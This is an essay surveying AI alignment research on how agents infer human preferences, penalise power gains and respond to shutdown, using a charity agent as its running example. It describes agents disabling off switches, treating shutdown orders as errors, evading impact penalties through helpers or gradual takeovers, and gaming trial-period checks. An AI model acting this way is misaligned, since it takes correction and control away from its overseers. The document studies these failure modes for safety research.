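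P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past actions and states ending in s₀ | θ)

The algorithm adjusts θ to make the observed state as likely as possible, taking account of a prior over rewards. It then multiplies the reward in the robot's instructions by a weight and adds the inferred reward.

In the two vase tests, an intact vase is evidence that a person cares about it only if someone who didn't care might have broken it. Suppose someone who didn't care would break a vase in their path on half of all trips across a room, and someone who cared would never break it. Starting from even odds, one trip that leaves the vase intact raises the probability that the person cares to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. After five such trips, it is 0.97. For a vase far from the person's route, the probability stays at 0.5 because the vase would survive either way.

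In the test with the distant vase, the robot did better when it did not know where the person had started. It then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it inferred that she cared about the vase and went round it. Another test included a toy train that moved by itself. The algorithm did not treat the train's position as evidence of anyone's preferences, but it still avoided breaking the train. A rival method that penalised any change from the initial state immediately broke the train to stop it moving.

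The same reasoning can apply to ownership, although Shah and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the food supplier has been independent for 20 years, and the charity could have bought it throughout that time. If the charity did not mind takeovers, it might have bought the supplier with a probability of 0.1 each year. The chance that the supplier would still be independent is then 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If a charity that minded takeovers would never have bought it, the agent's probability that the charity minds rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

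But if the charity could never have afforded to buy the supplier, the supplier's independence is no evidence of the charity's preferences. An agent that considered these two histories equally likely would end up with a probability of 0.64. Existing ownership is therefore good evidence about takeovers that people could have carried out but did not, and much weaker evidence about takeovers that only a very capable agent makes possible.

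Institutions may be more informative because people work to maintain them. Requiring two signatures slows the charity's payments, so people who did not care who controlled the money would have little reason to keep the rule. Audits, term limits for board members and laws against monopolies also take effort to maintain. An agent that understood why people put up with these burdens could infer that they want to keep control divided, even in situations the rules do not cover.

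The world also contains evidence that people want to accumulate resources. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, a robot with no stated task found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that the owner wanted apples in the basket and kept picking them. Likewise, if the charity's reserves had doubled in five years, its agent might conclude that it should keep building them up. And if several firms share a market, this might be because each tried to dominate it and failed.

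The algorithm could infer the wrong reward from such a stalemate because it assumes that one person with one reward produced the state of the world. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, which might help separate each person's tasks from background conditions that all of them wanted to preserve. For the charity's agent, the two-signature rule might be one of these shared conditions. Even then, adding the inferred reward to the instructed one would only penalize breaking the rule, and a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty.

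People value some conditions that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but which is there in spite of human activity. Their algorithm would not infer that people want it. They think this matters little for household robots but could be important for more capable systems. The absence of any single owner of the world's food supply may be similar. If nobody owns it all mainly because nobody has been able to, an agent that gained that ability could not infer from the current ownership that people would object to its taking everything.

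## Penalising gains in power instead of inferring a limit

An agent that checks only for unfamiliar features can miss a gain in what it can do, such as permission to sign contracts alone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) sets out *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which directly measures the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals and penalises any action that changes that ability.

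### What the agent pays for

In its simplest form, AUP replaces the written reward with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the written reward for taking action a in state s. The sum covers n *auxiliary* goals, which the designer can pick or generate at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn under goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the difference between the two Qs measures how much the action improves or worsens the agent's ability to achieve goal i, compared with doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute value, it penalises a gain as much as a loss of the same size. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Turner and colleagues suggest reading it loosely as the designer's view of how wrong the written reward might be.

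Suppose the auxiliary goals are the ten projects the charity's board might choose. Their average Q-value is 0.2 if the agent does nothing and 1.0 if it persuades the board to drop the second-signature rule, so the penalty for persuading the board is 0.8λ. If the board was about to drop the rule anyway, doing nothing would also lead to 1.0 and the penalty would be zero.

This penalty applies whether or not the treasurer had ever thought about signatures. But publishing the names of families who receive food parcels might not change the agent's ability to carry out the ten projects, so the agent would receive no penalty for it, however strongly the treasurer would object.

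The penalty also discourages gains in power without ruling them out. If λ is 1 and signing alone would earn an extra 0.1 a month, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the benefit totals 1.0. That exceeds the penalty of 0.8, so the agent goes ahead.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in power as well as losses to keep the agent correctable, even though a designer would welcome an agent that became better at the right goal. An agent that expects people to shut it down can improve its prospects for almost any goal by hiding in the factory. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

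### The assistance game keeps the sign

Turner later studied the delayed-specification game, in which the principal reveals the true reward at some random time. If the chance of this is p at each step, Proposition 3.3 of Turner and colleagues' paper on that game gives a reward function whose best policy solves it:

R_M(sᵢ) = R̄(sᵢ) + p / (1 − p) × E[V*(sᵢ) − V*(sᵢ^∅)]

R̄ is again the average candidate reward, and V* is the most reward the agent could get under a candidate. sᵢ^∅ is the state the world would be in at step i if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. E is the average over the candidates.

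This resembles AUP, with R̄ in place of the written reward and p / (1 − p) in place of λ, but it does not take the absolute value of the change in ability. So when ability rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and p is 10%, the agent gains 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.09, instead of being penalised.

| Change in ability | AUP | Assistance game, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.8λ | +0.09 |
| From 1.0 to 0.2 | −0.8λ | −0.09 |

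The assistance game counts the 0.09 again at every step the agent spends in the stronger position, while AUP penalises the agent once, when it acts. In Proposition 3.3, the comparison with the default policy doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent can't alter V*(sᵢ^∅). In AUP, the comparison with doing nothing determines what counts as a change.

The two formulas treat losses the same way but gains differently because they are based on different assumptions about correction. In the game, the principal's message always arrives and the agent always acts on it, so extra ability can only help. AUP allows for an agent that might use extra ability to avoid the message. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game.

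### Crates, pedestrians and off switches

The researchers did test how well an AUP agent does by the game's standard. In a small grid world called Options, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be permanently stuck. In another, called Damage, it has to avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth. They supposed that the agent would be corrected at step 10, and scored it on the discounted true reward it had earned by then plus the most it could still earn afterwards. They compared AUP, using 20 random auxiliary goals, with an agent that only optimised the written reward, and repeated the scoring with different true rewards.

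| AUP's advantage over the plain agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random true rewards on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean advantage on those rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on those rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| True reward: reach the goal, avoid the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| True reward: the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages come mostly from avoiding a single accident. The intended reward subtracts 2 for the side effect, and at the paper's discount factor of 0.996, losing 2 at every step forever adds up to 500. The last row, which is more informative, shows that the AUP agent kept almost all of its ability to pursue the opposite of what the designer wanted. This is desirable in an agent that may have been given the wrong goal. On random goals in Damage, though, it did no better than the plain agent in a typical case, and Turner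 and colleagues do not know why the two worlds differ.

They also tried removing the absolute value while keeping the minus sign, which penalised gains in ability and rewarded losses. The resulting agent behaved exactly like the AUP agent. These two worlds therefore provide little evidence about how an agent should treat gains, which is where AUP and the assistance game differ.

Correction, one of the five worlds in the 2019 paper, does bear on it. In this world, a switch turns the agent off after two steps unless the agent disables it. An AUP agent that planned ahead left the switch alone, and it also behaved well in the other four worlds. A version that was penalised only for losses disabled the switch, as did relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises only losses of access to states.

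A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, also failed. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. An agent that did nothing could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seemed to gain only one extra step of staying on. With an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, the penalty was based on a difference of 1 instead of 250. The planning agent avoided this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, so it could detect that leaving the switch alone led to shutdown.

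### A larger test

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent's written reward is for creating or removing cells of certain colours and ignores green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the green patterns ended up differing from what they would have been without the agent.

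Random goals over so many states would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the plain agent's | Reward, compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
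| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so the damage can be measured with almost any goal. They were also surprised that using four or eight goals did not improve the results, since extra goals had helped in the small worlds.

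SafeLife is good evidence that AUP can reduce damage without a list of what not to break. It is weaker evidence that AUP limits gains in power, because the game contains no one the agent could take control from.

### Baselines, goals and helpers

AUP's results depend heavily on what the agent compares its actions with. In the 2019 experiments, an agent that compared the world with its starting state stopped a pallet that was already moving towards a person, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. Another agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, then put the vase back to be destroyed, because the vase would have been destroyed without the agent. An agent that compared each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both mistakes.

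Even with a fresh comparison at each step, an agent can reduce its total penalty by gaining power gradually. The 2019 version of AUP divides the penalty by the agent's present ability, so that the units of reward don't matter. A single jump from 0.2 to 1.0 then incurs a penalty of λ × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4λ. Eight steps of 0.1 incur a total of λ × (0.1 / 0.2 + 0.1 / 0.3 + ... + 0.1 / 0.9), or about 1.8λ. The charity's agent could therefore more than halve the penalty for taking over the supplier by buying it in pieces. Without the division, the total would be 0.8λ either way, but the designer would have to choose λ to suit the units of reward.

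The penalty also depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If they were "print the newsletter" and "answer the emails", controlling a food supplier would help with neither, so the agent would not be penalised for it. Raising λ does not fix a poor set of goals, and in SafeLife a high enough λ made the agent stop moving.

A third difficulty is that the penalty measures only what the agent itself can do. Suppose the charity's agent writes a second program to help it, gives this helper the bank login and lets it run the expansion. The helper could keep the agent's own power exactly as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, for instance by refusing some of the agent's requests. The agent would then incur no further penalty while the helper took over the supplier.

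One reply is to choose auxiliary goals so that creating a helper triggers a penalty. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that this requires a general definition of a helper, which he suspects nobody can give. The penalty would also have to exceed the total penalty the agent avoids by creating the helper. If working alone incurred a penalty of 0.1λ a month for 100 months, the agent would accept a single penalty of 0.8λ to avoid it.

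### Rewarding the person's ability to act

Instead of restricting the agent's power, a designer can reward the agent for increasing the person's. The usual measure of power is empowerment, and the result depends on whose empowerment the agent maximises. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment, and the agents gathered resources, altered their surroundings and built a house in the survival game Crafter.

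Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, have an assistant maximise the person's empowerment instead:

E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aᴴₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much an observer learns about the later state from knowing the action. If a person is equally likely to press either of two buttons, the mutual information is one bit when each button opens a different room and zero when both open the same room. The assistant needs to see what the person does but doesn't need to work out why.

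Myers and colleagues prove that this helps people get what they want, under some strong assumptions. If the person might have any goal, with no part of the world favoured over another, and can eventually reach every state, then over a long enough horizon

√(empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

where β is how reliably the person chooses well and e is about 2.72. High empowerment thus guarantees some minimum reward, averaged over all the goals the person might have. It guarantees nothing for the goal the person does have. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant devoted to keeping options open might get in the way. The charity's treasurer would meet the same resistance on signing a five-year contract for a new roof.

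They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated person.

| Kitchen | Empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | Inferring the reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred a reward did worse than random play in the cramped kitchen, which shows how much harm a bad inference can do. An older empowerment method, which estimates influence from random simulations, did not beat random play in any of the three kitchens.

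Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that suggest code. They trained the assistant to write only the stretch of code that a language model could readily predict, and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. But a predictable decision can still be important. A treasurer who has refused every takeover will very predictably refuse the next one, but would still expect to make that decision in person.

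### Other people's options

Someone has to decide whose empowerment counts, because an assistant that empowers its user can leave a bystander with less control. It often did so in the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues. In one type of layout, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way.

They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose an assistant makes ten more trades that harm the bystander than a random assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2, for a total of at least 2. If the assistant's other actions can restore at most 1.5, the bystander loses empowerment overall. The bystander may still be able to reach every part of the grid, but only when someone else makes it possible. Measures of which states remain reachable would miss that loss.

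Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to build fairness into the objective. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

W_h = log₂ Σ_g V_h(g)²

V_h(g) is the probability that person h would achieve goal g, allowing for human error and for what the agent is likely to do. Squaring it favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while four outcomes that each succeed half the time give log₂(4 × ¼), or zero. The agent's reward at each moment combines everyone's power:

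U = −(Σ_h 2^(−ξW_h))^η

The parameter ξ controls how much the agent favours people with little power, and η, slightly above 1, discourages it from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. With ξ = 1, the agent divides 1 by each person's effective number of options, adds up the results, and tries to keep the sum small. If a takeover cuts the supplier's options from 100 to 50, the sum rises by 0.01. Raising the treasurer's options from 20 to 26 lowers the sum by about 0.012, so the agent approves the takeover.

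The answer would change if the supplier had only two options. Taking one away would raise the sum by 0.5. The treasurer also starts with two options and so contributes only 0.5 to the sum, which means that no gain to the treasurer, however large, can outweigh the loss. This is close to a side-constraint, but with ξ = 1 it protects the supplier against the interests of only one other person. Large enough gains to two people would justify the loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that the protection holds against k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting the supplier against the interests of a million people would require a ξ of about 20.

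The experimental evidence is much thinner than the theory. In a small grid world, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test fairness between people.

The analysis predicts that the robot will defer to people in some useful ways. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts delayed results by a factor of 0.99 per step, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once. Asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again would lower it slightly. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to leave its pause button working in most cases. But they expect it to usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

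Unlike AUP, this objective does not penalise the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot doing research might share all its findings and still gain more from them than people did, if some were findings that only the robot could understand. Likewise, the charity's agent could hold the only password to every account, provided it reliably did what the treasurer asked. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will one day start to act at random or work against people's power. It would then have a reason to give the treasurer a password too.

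## When the agent's model of the person is wrong

To learn from a person, an agent needs a list of rewards the person might have, an account of how people with each reward behave, and a list of the options the person was choosing from. If any of these is wrong, the agent could misread the treasurer's objection to a takeover, even if the treasurer states it plainly. In the off-switch game, the trouble came from people who gave wrong answers, but here the agent can misread the person even when the person answers correctly.

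### When no candidate reward is right

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied an agent whose programmers may have made a sign error. A person recommends an action at each step, and the agent decides whether to follow the advice. The person's reward depends on a number θ, which only the person knows and which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent has the right formula for the reward with probability 0.9. Otherwise, a minus sign in its formula has become a plus, and the agent never considers that possibility.

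For the charity, let θ be 1 if the treasurer strongly objects to taking over the food supplier.

| Outcome | Treasurer does not mind (θ = 0) | Treasurer objects (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, true reward (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Takeover, faulty agent's formula (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |
| Leave the supplier alone from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down partway through | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the treasurer objects to the takeover, but the faulty agent starts it anyway and the treasurer orders it to shut down. The agent assumes that people recommend the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise pick at random. By its formula, shutting down would be a mistake whether or not the treasurer objects, because it would give up either 54 or 2. The agent therefore treats the order as a slip. Slips are equally likely under both values of θ, so its odds stay even no matter how often the treasurer repeats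 the order. It carries on because it expects (2 + 54) / 2 = 28 from doing so and 0 from shutting down.

This happens in 5% of cases and loses the treasurer 50 each time. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95%, the game is worth about −1.05 to the treasurer, so the treasurer would do better without the agent.

Carey then tries some repairs. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the treasurer can tell it to leave the supplier alone and stop it if it goes ahead, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach the takeover by a route that avoids the off switch, the faulty agent takes that route, in case somebody presses the switch by mistake. Adding a reward of 100 for shutting down makes the faulty agent stop, but it also makes an agent with the correct formula stop, so that agent does no useful work.

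A subtler fix gives the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from continuing. Very small differences in reward then determine whether it can be shut down. The faulty agent lets the treasurer stop it if avoiding the switch would lower its reward by 0.01, but it avoids the switch if doing so would raise its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

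A programmer might find a sign error, but an omission is harder to notice. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about always has some chance of acting badly, however many orders it observes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model showed how a robot runs down the attributes its objective omits. They also prove, as their main theorem, that optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you name if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. This holds, for example, if the attributes' benefits add up and each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

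Suppose the charity's fund is already so large that another $1,000 is worth 0.1 to the treasurer. The agent can raise each $1,000 by using up one unit of the suppliers' goodwill, which is worth 1, so every exchange leaves the treasurer worse off by 0.9. The total loss is 4.5 if the suppliers have 5 units of goodwill left, and 900 if they have 1,000. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper summarized the result by saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if the world contains an arbitrarily bad region. The summary of the reviews also includes a concern about how the results apply to current real-world settings.

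The theorem is about a single fixed objective, but uncertainty about the objective does not avoid the problem if every candidate reward omits the same thing. If no candidate includes the suppliers' independence, neither their average nor the worst case among them does, so an expected-reward agent and a worst-case planner will both sacrifice that independence for anything the candidates do include.

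Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level. It could not then do this kind of harm, but it would have to recognise the things nobody had mentioned. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective. This fails in the worst case, because the agent might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain, and the person does best to switch it off at once. But each short stretch of work helps if the agent wastes nothing, the objective always lists what currently matters most, and the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react. An agent that could buy the supplier overnight would break the last condition.

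### Mistaking means for ends

An agent can miss the true reward even when it is among the candidates, if the agent misunderstands why people act as they do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

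They separate the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards a person can expect to follow. An agent that mixes the two will pursue means as if they were ends. They use a three-state example, which also fits the charity, to show how much harm even a slight mixture can do.

In an ordinary month the reward is 0. About once in 98 months, the charity gets a chance to build reserves, which has a reward of −1 because the money comes out of that month's food parcels. The next month it can spend the reserves on a new kitchen, for a reward of 100, and then return to ordinary running. It can also keep building reserves indefinitely. Suppose the agent has learned every reward correctly except the one for a month of building reserves, which it takes to be 5 instead of −1.

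| Policy | Average by the agent's reward | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Build reserves, open a kitchen, repeat | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Go on building reserves forever | 5 | −1 |

The agent never opens a kitchen, which is the worst possible policy by the treasurer's standards. An error equal to 6% of the reward for a kitchen led to this policy, and even a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value would be enough to produce it. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect if the final goal is rewarding enough and takes long enough to reach again.

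Two properties make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to stay in, but their own reward is well below average.

A common way of learning rewards produces the mixture by itself. People look at two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The learner assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, but they also consider where the clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues show that if each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, a learner with unlimited data recovers the value of each state, up to a constant, and takes it for the reward. With longer clips, it learns a blend of reward and value. In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*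 with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to fetch a key.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real mixtures of reward and value to be messier than their definition allows. But money and position fit the description better than almost anything else. They help with nearly every goal, so people constantly work for them and give plenty of evidence of wanting them. People can usually keep them once they have them, while the things they are for, such as a new kitchen or a long retirement, come rarely. Getting and keeping them is often tedious. An agent that watched the treasurer give up evenings to chase donations might conclude that the treasurer loves money, and so infer an appetite for resources when it should have inferred a limit.

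Choices also depend on what people believe. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the learner fit two functions at once, one for the reward within a clip and one for the person's estimate of what follows. For example, a chess player may nearly always prefer positions in which the opponent has lost a queen. The method can attribute this preference to the player's estimate of the chances of winning and learn a reward for winning alone, even if the player's estimates are wrong.

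Their theorem, however, assumes the person thinks any clip's effects on the future eventually fade. This assumption is reasonable for the loss of a queen in one chess game among many. It would not hold for a takeover that permanently settled who controlled the food supply, so the guarantee is weakest for the gains in power that would matter most.

People may also be short-sighted. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational people and found that treating them all as roughly rational damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead takes a nearby reward and never sees a larger one further off. The agent concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more.

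### Options the person never had

The agent can make the same mistake by assuming that the person considered options she did not. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

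Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the robot's list of options compares with the person's, and by whether the best option on either list was actually available to the person. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds with lava, then measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options.

| Robot's list, compared with the real one | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
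|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Adds extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

In every class, the typical error did no harm. Regret can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident of the truth. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other.

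The last row is different, with a worst case of 24.7. In this row, the option the person chose can be the worst one on the robot's list. In one run, a simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and a lot of lava.

Something similar could happen at the charity. Suppose a rent rise meant it could survive only by merging with a food bank that had 30 staff or one that had 40, and the treasurer reluctantly chose the smaller. An agent that mistakenly believes the alternatives were merging with a food bank that had 10 staff or not merging at all will think the treasurer rejected both in favour of a bigger organisation, and may offer to arrange another merger.

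Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming the person had many options, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. Whether this is safe for inferring unstated limits depends on the kind of evidence. If the agent wrongly thinks the charity could have bought the supplier years ago, it will take the supplier's independence as a sign that the treasurer minds takeovers, and it will be more cautious as a result.

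With a written instruction, the error goes the other way. Take the two plans from the original charity example, index funds and an expansion with four takeovers, and suppose the treasurer could have written a weight of 0 or −2 on takeovers. If the agent wrongly believes the treasurer had both plans in mind, then under inverse reward design with β = 1, it expects an indifferent treasurer to write 0 with probability 0.99 and one who minds takeovers to write 0 with probability 0.05. When the instruction leaves takeovers out, which amounts to a weight of 0, the agent takes the omission as evidence of indifference, and its probability that the treasurer minds falls from 0.5 to about 0.05.

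### How much error is too much?

All this suggests that assistance games leave little room for error, because a slightly wrong model of people gives a slightly wrong reward, which a capable agent then pursues fully. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the construction in their proof is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the agent observed.

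The expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, under the further assumption that, roughly, making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to how these people played.

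This is good news for anyone trying to improve models of people. It is weaker evidence about what the agent will do, because Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward's parameters, and they acknowledge that in some environments small errors there can have large effects on behavior. The charity that never opens a kitchen is in such an environment.

One reply is to make the agent uncertain about more things, including how people behave. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for instance, describes an assistance game in which the person's tastes and degree of rationality are both unknown. An agent could likewise keep one model in which the treasurer loves money and another in which the treasurer values money as a means to something else. Seeing the treasurer chase donations would raise the agent's confidence in both models,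 so it would have a reason to ask which was right.

Carey points out that broader uncertainty would have to cover everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all.

An agent might instead notice that none of its candidate rewards fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider a robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down towards the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards depends on distance from the table. An ordinary learner would pick the candidate that best fits the pushes, even if the fit is poor. Their robot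 also estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, along with the reward. If the pushes look almost random under every candidate, the estimate of β is low and the robot learns little from them.

This would help with a treasurer whose orders made no sense under any candidate. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing candidate for a little noise, especially when it has so many candidates that almost any single input fits at least one of them. It would then need much more evidence to notice that one was missing.

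An agent can also pass a check on its predictions when it should fail. In one of Carey's examples, an agent obeys for a trial period and then acts alone if it has predicted the person's choices well. It cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action and predicts perfectly. After the trial, it always carries out the bad one. Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The agent would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, which Carey thinks is feasible within an assistance game.

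Shah replies instead that really gross errors may be hard to make. A huge amount of evidence shows that people do not want to be murdered, and people can also say so. A model of behaviour could be wrong in many details without leading an agent to conclude that murder was fine.

Suppose an agent starts from even odds on whether people object to being killed, then sees 20 independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if they object as if they don't. It ends at about 3.5 billion to 1 that they object. If the correct ratio was 2 instead of 3, the odds should have been about a million to 1, and the agent would act the same way.

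The evidence about gathering resources is more mixed than the evidence about murder. People save, seek promotion, merge their companies and admire those who get rich, but they also maintain rules that keep power divided and resent a neighbour who buys up the street. Suppose ten pieces of evidence point each way, all with a ratio of 3, so that the agent's odds are even. An error that made no difference to the question of murder can now decide the answer. If the agent slightly overrates the evidence for gathering more and gives each piece a ratio of 4, its odds become (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, in favour of gathering more.

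Shah's point probably extends to theft and seizing power by force, since nearly every society punishes both. It gives much less protection against legal, gradual gains that the agent makes on its principal's behalf, such as buying the supplier's debt a little at a time. People approve of some of these gains and hate others, often depending on who gains control and whether anyone agreed to it. An agent could account for this if some of its candidate rewards distinguished power that people had granted from power taken without asking. If none of them did, more evidence would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

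## How growing capability changes the agent's caution

Uncertainty about the goal makes an agent cautious, and growing capability can weaken that caution in three ways. As the agent learns, it becomes more confident, whether or not what it has learned is right, so it has less reason to consult its principal. It may also judge a situation better than its principal does, and it can search through far more plans.

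### Learning leaves less to ask about

In the off-switch game, waiting for permission is worth what the agent would expect to lose by going ahead with actions the person would have stopped. Suppose the charity's agent proposes a purchase that it thinks is worth 1 on average, and its belief about the value is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the treasurer never errs, asking is worth

σ × n(1/σ) − N(−1/σ)

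where n is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and N is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point.

| Standard deviation | Value of asking | The same, if 1 means $1,000 | Treasurer's error rate above which the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | $396 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | $83 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | $4.25 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.2 cents | 0.0002% |

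Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the value of asking shrinks to zero as σ does, and very quickly. If the pieces of evidence are independent and equally informative, an agent needs sixteen times as much evidence to reduce its standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. The value of asking then falls about 47,000-fold, and the time the treasurer takes to glance at the question outweighs it. Even if the question took no time, the agent would act alone if it thought the treasurer gave more than one wrong answer in 560,000.

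*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a similar boundary for an agent that is unsure which of two games it is playing. The more strongly the agent believes the person is irrational, the more uncertain it has to be about the game before it will ask.

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, asking less is no loss, because the value of asking equals the expected harm of not asking. But the agent calculates that value from its own σ. If it uses a σ of 0.25 when its evidence supports a σ of 1, it values asking at 0.000002 instead of 0.083. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* therefore advises against estimating a person's utility with a model, such as a neural network, that gives no measure of its uncertainty.

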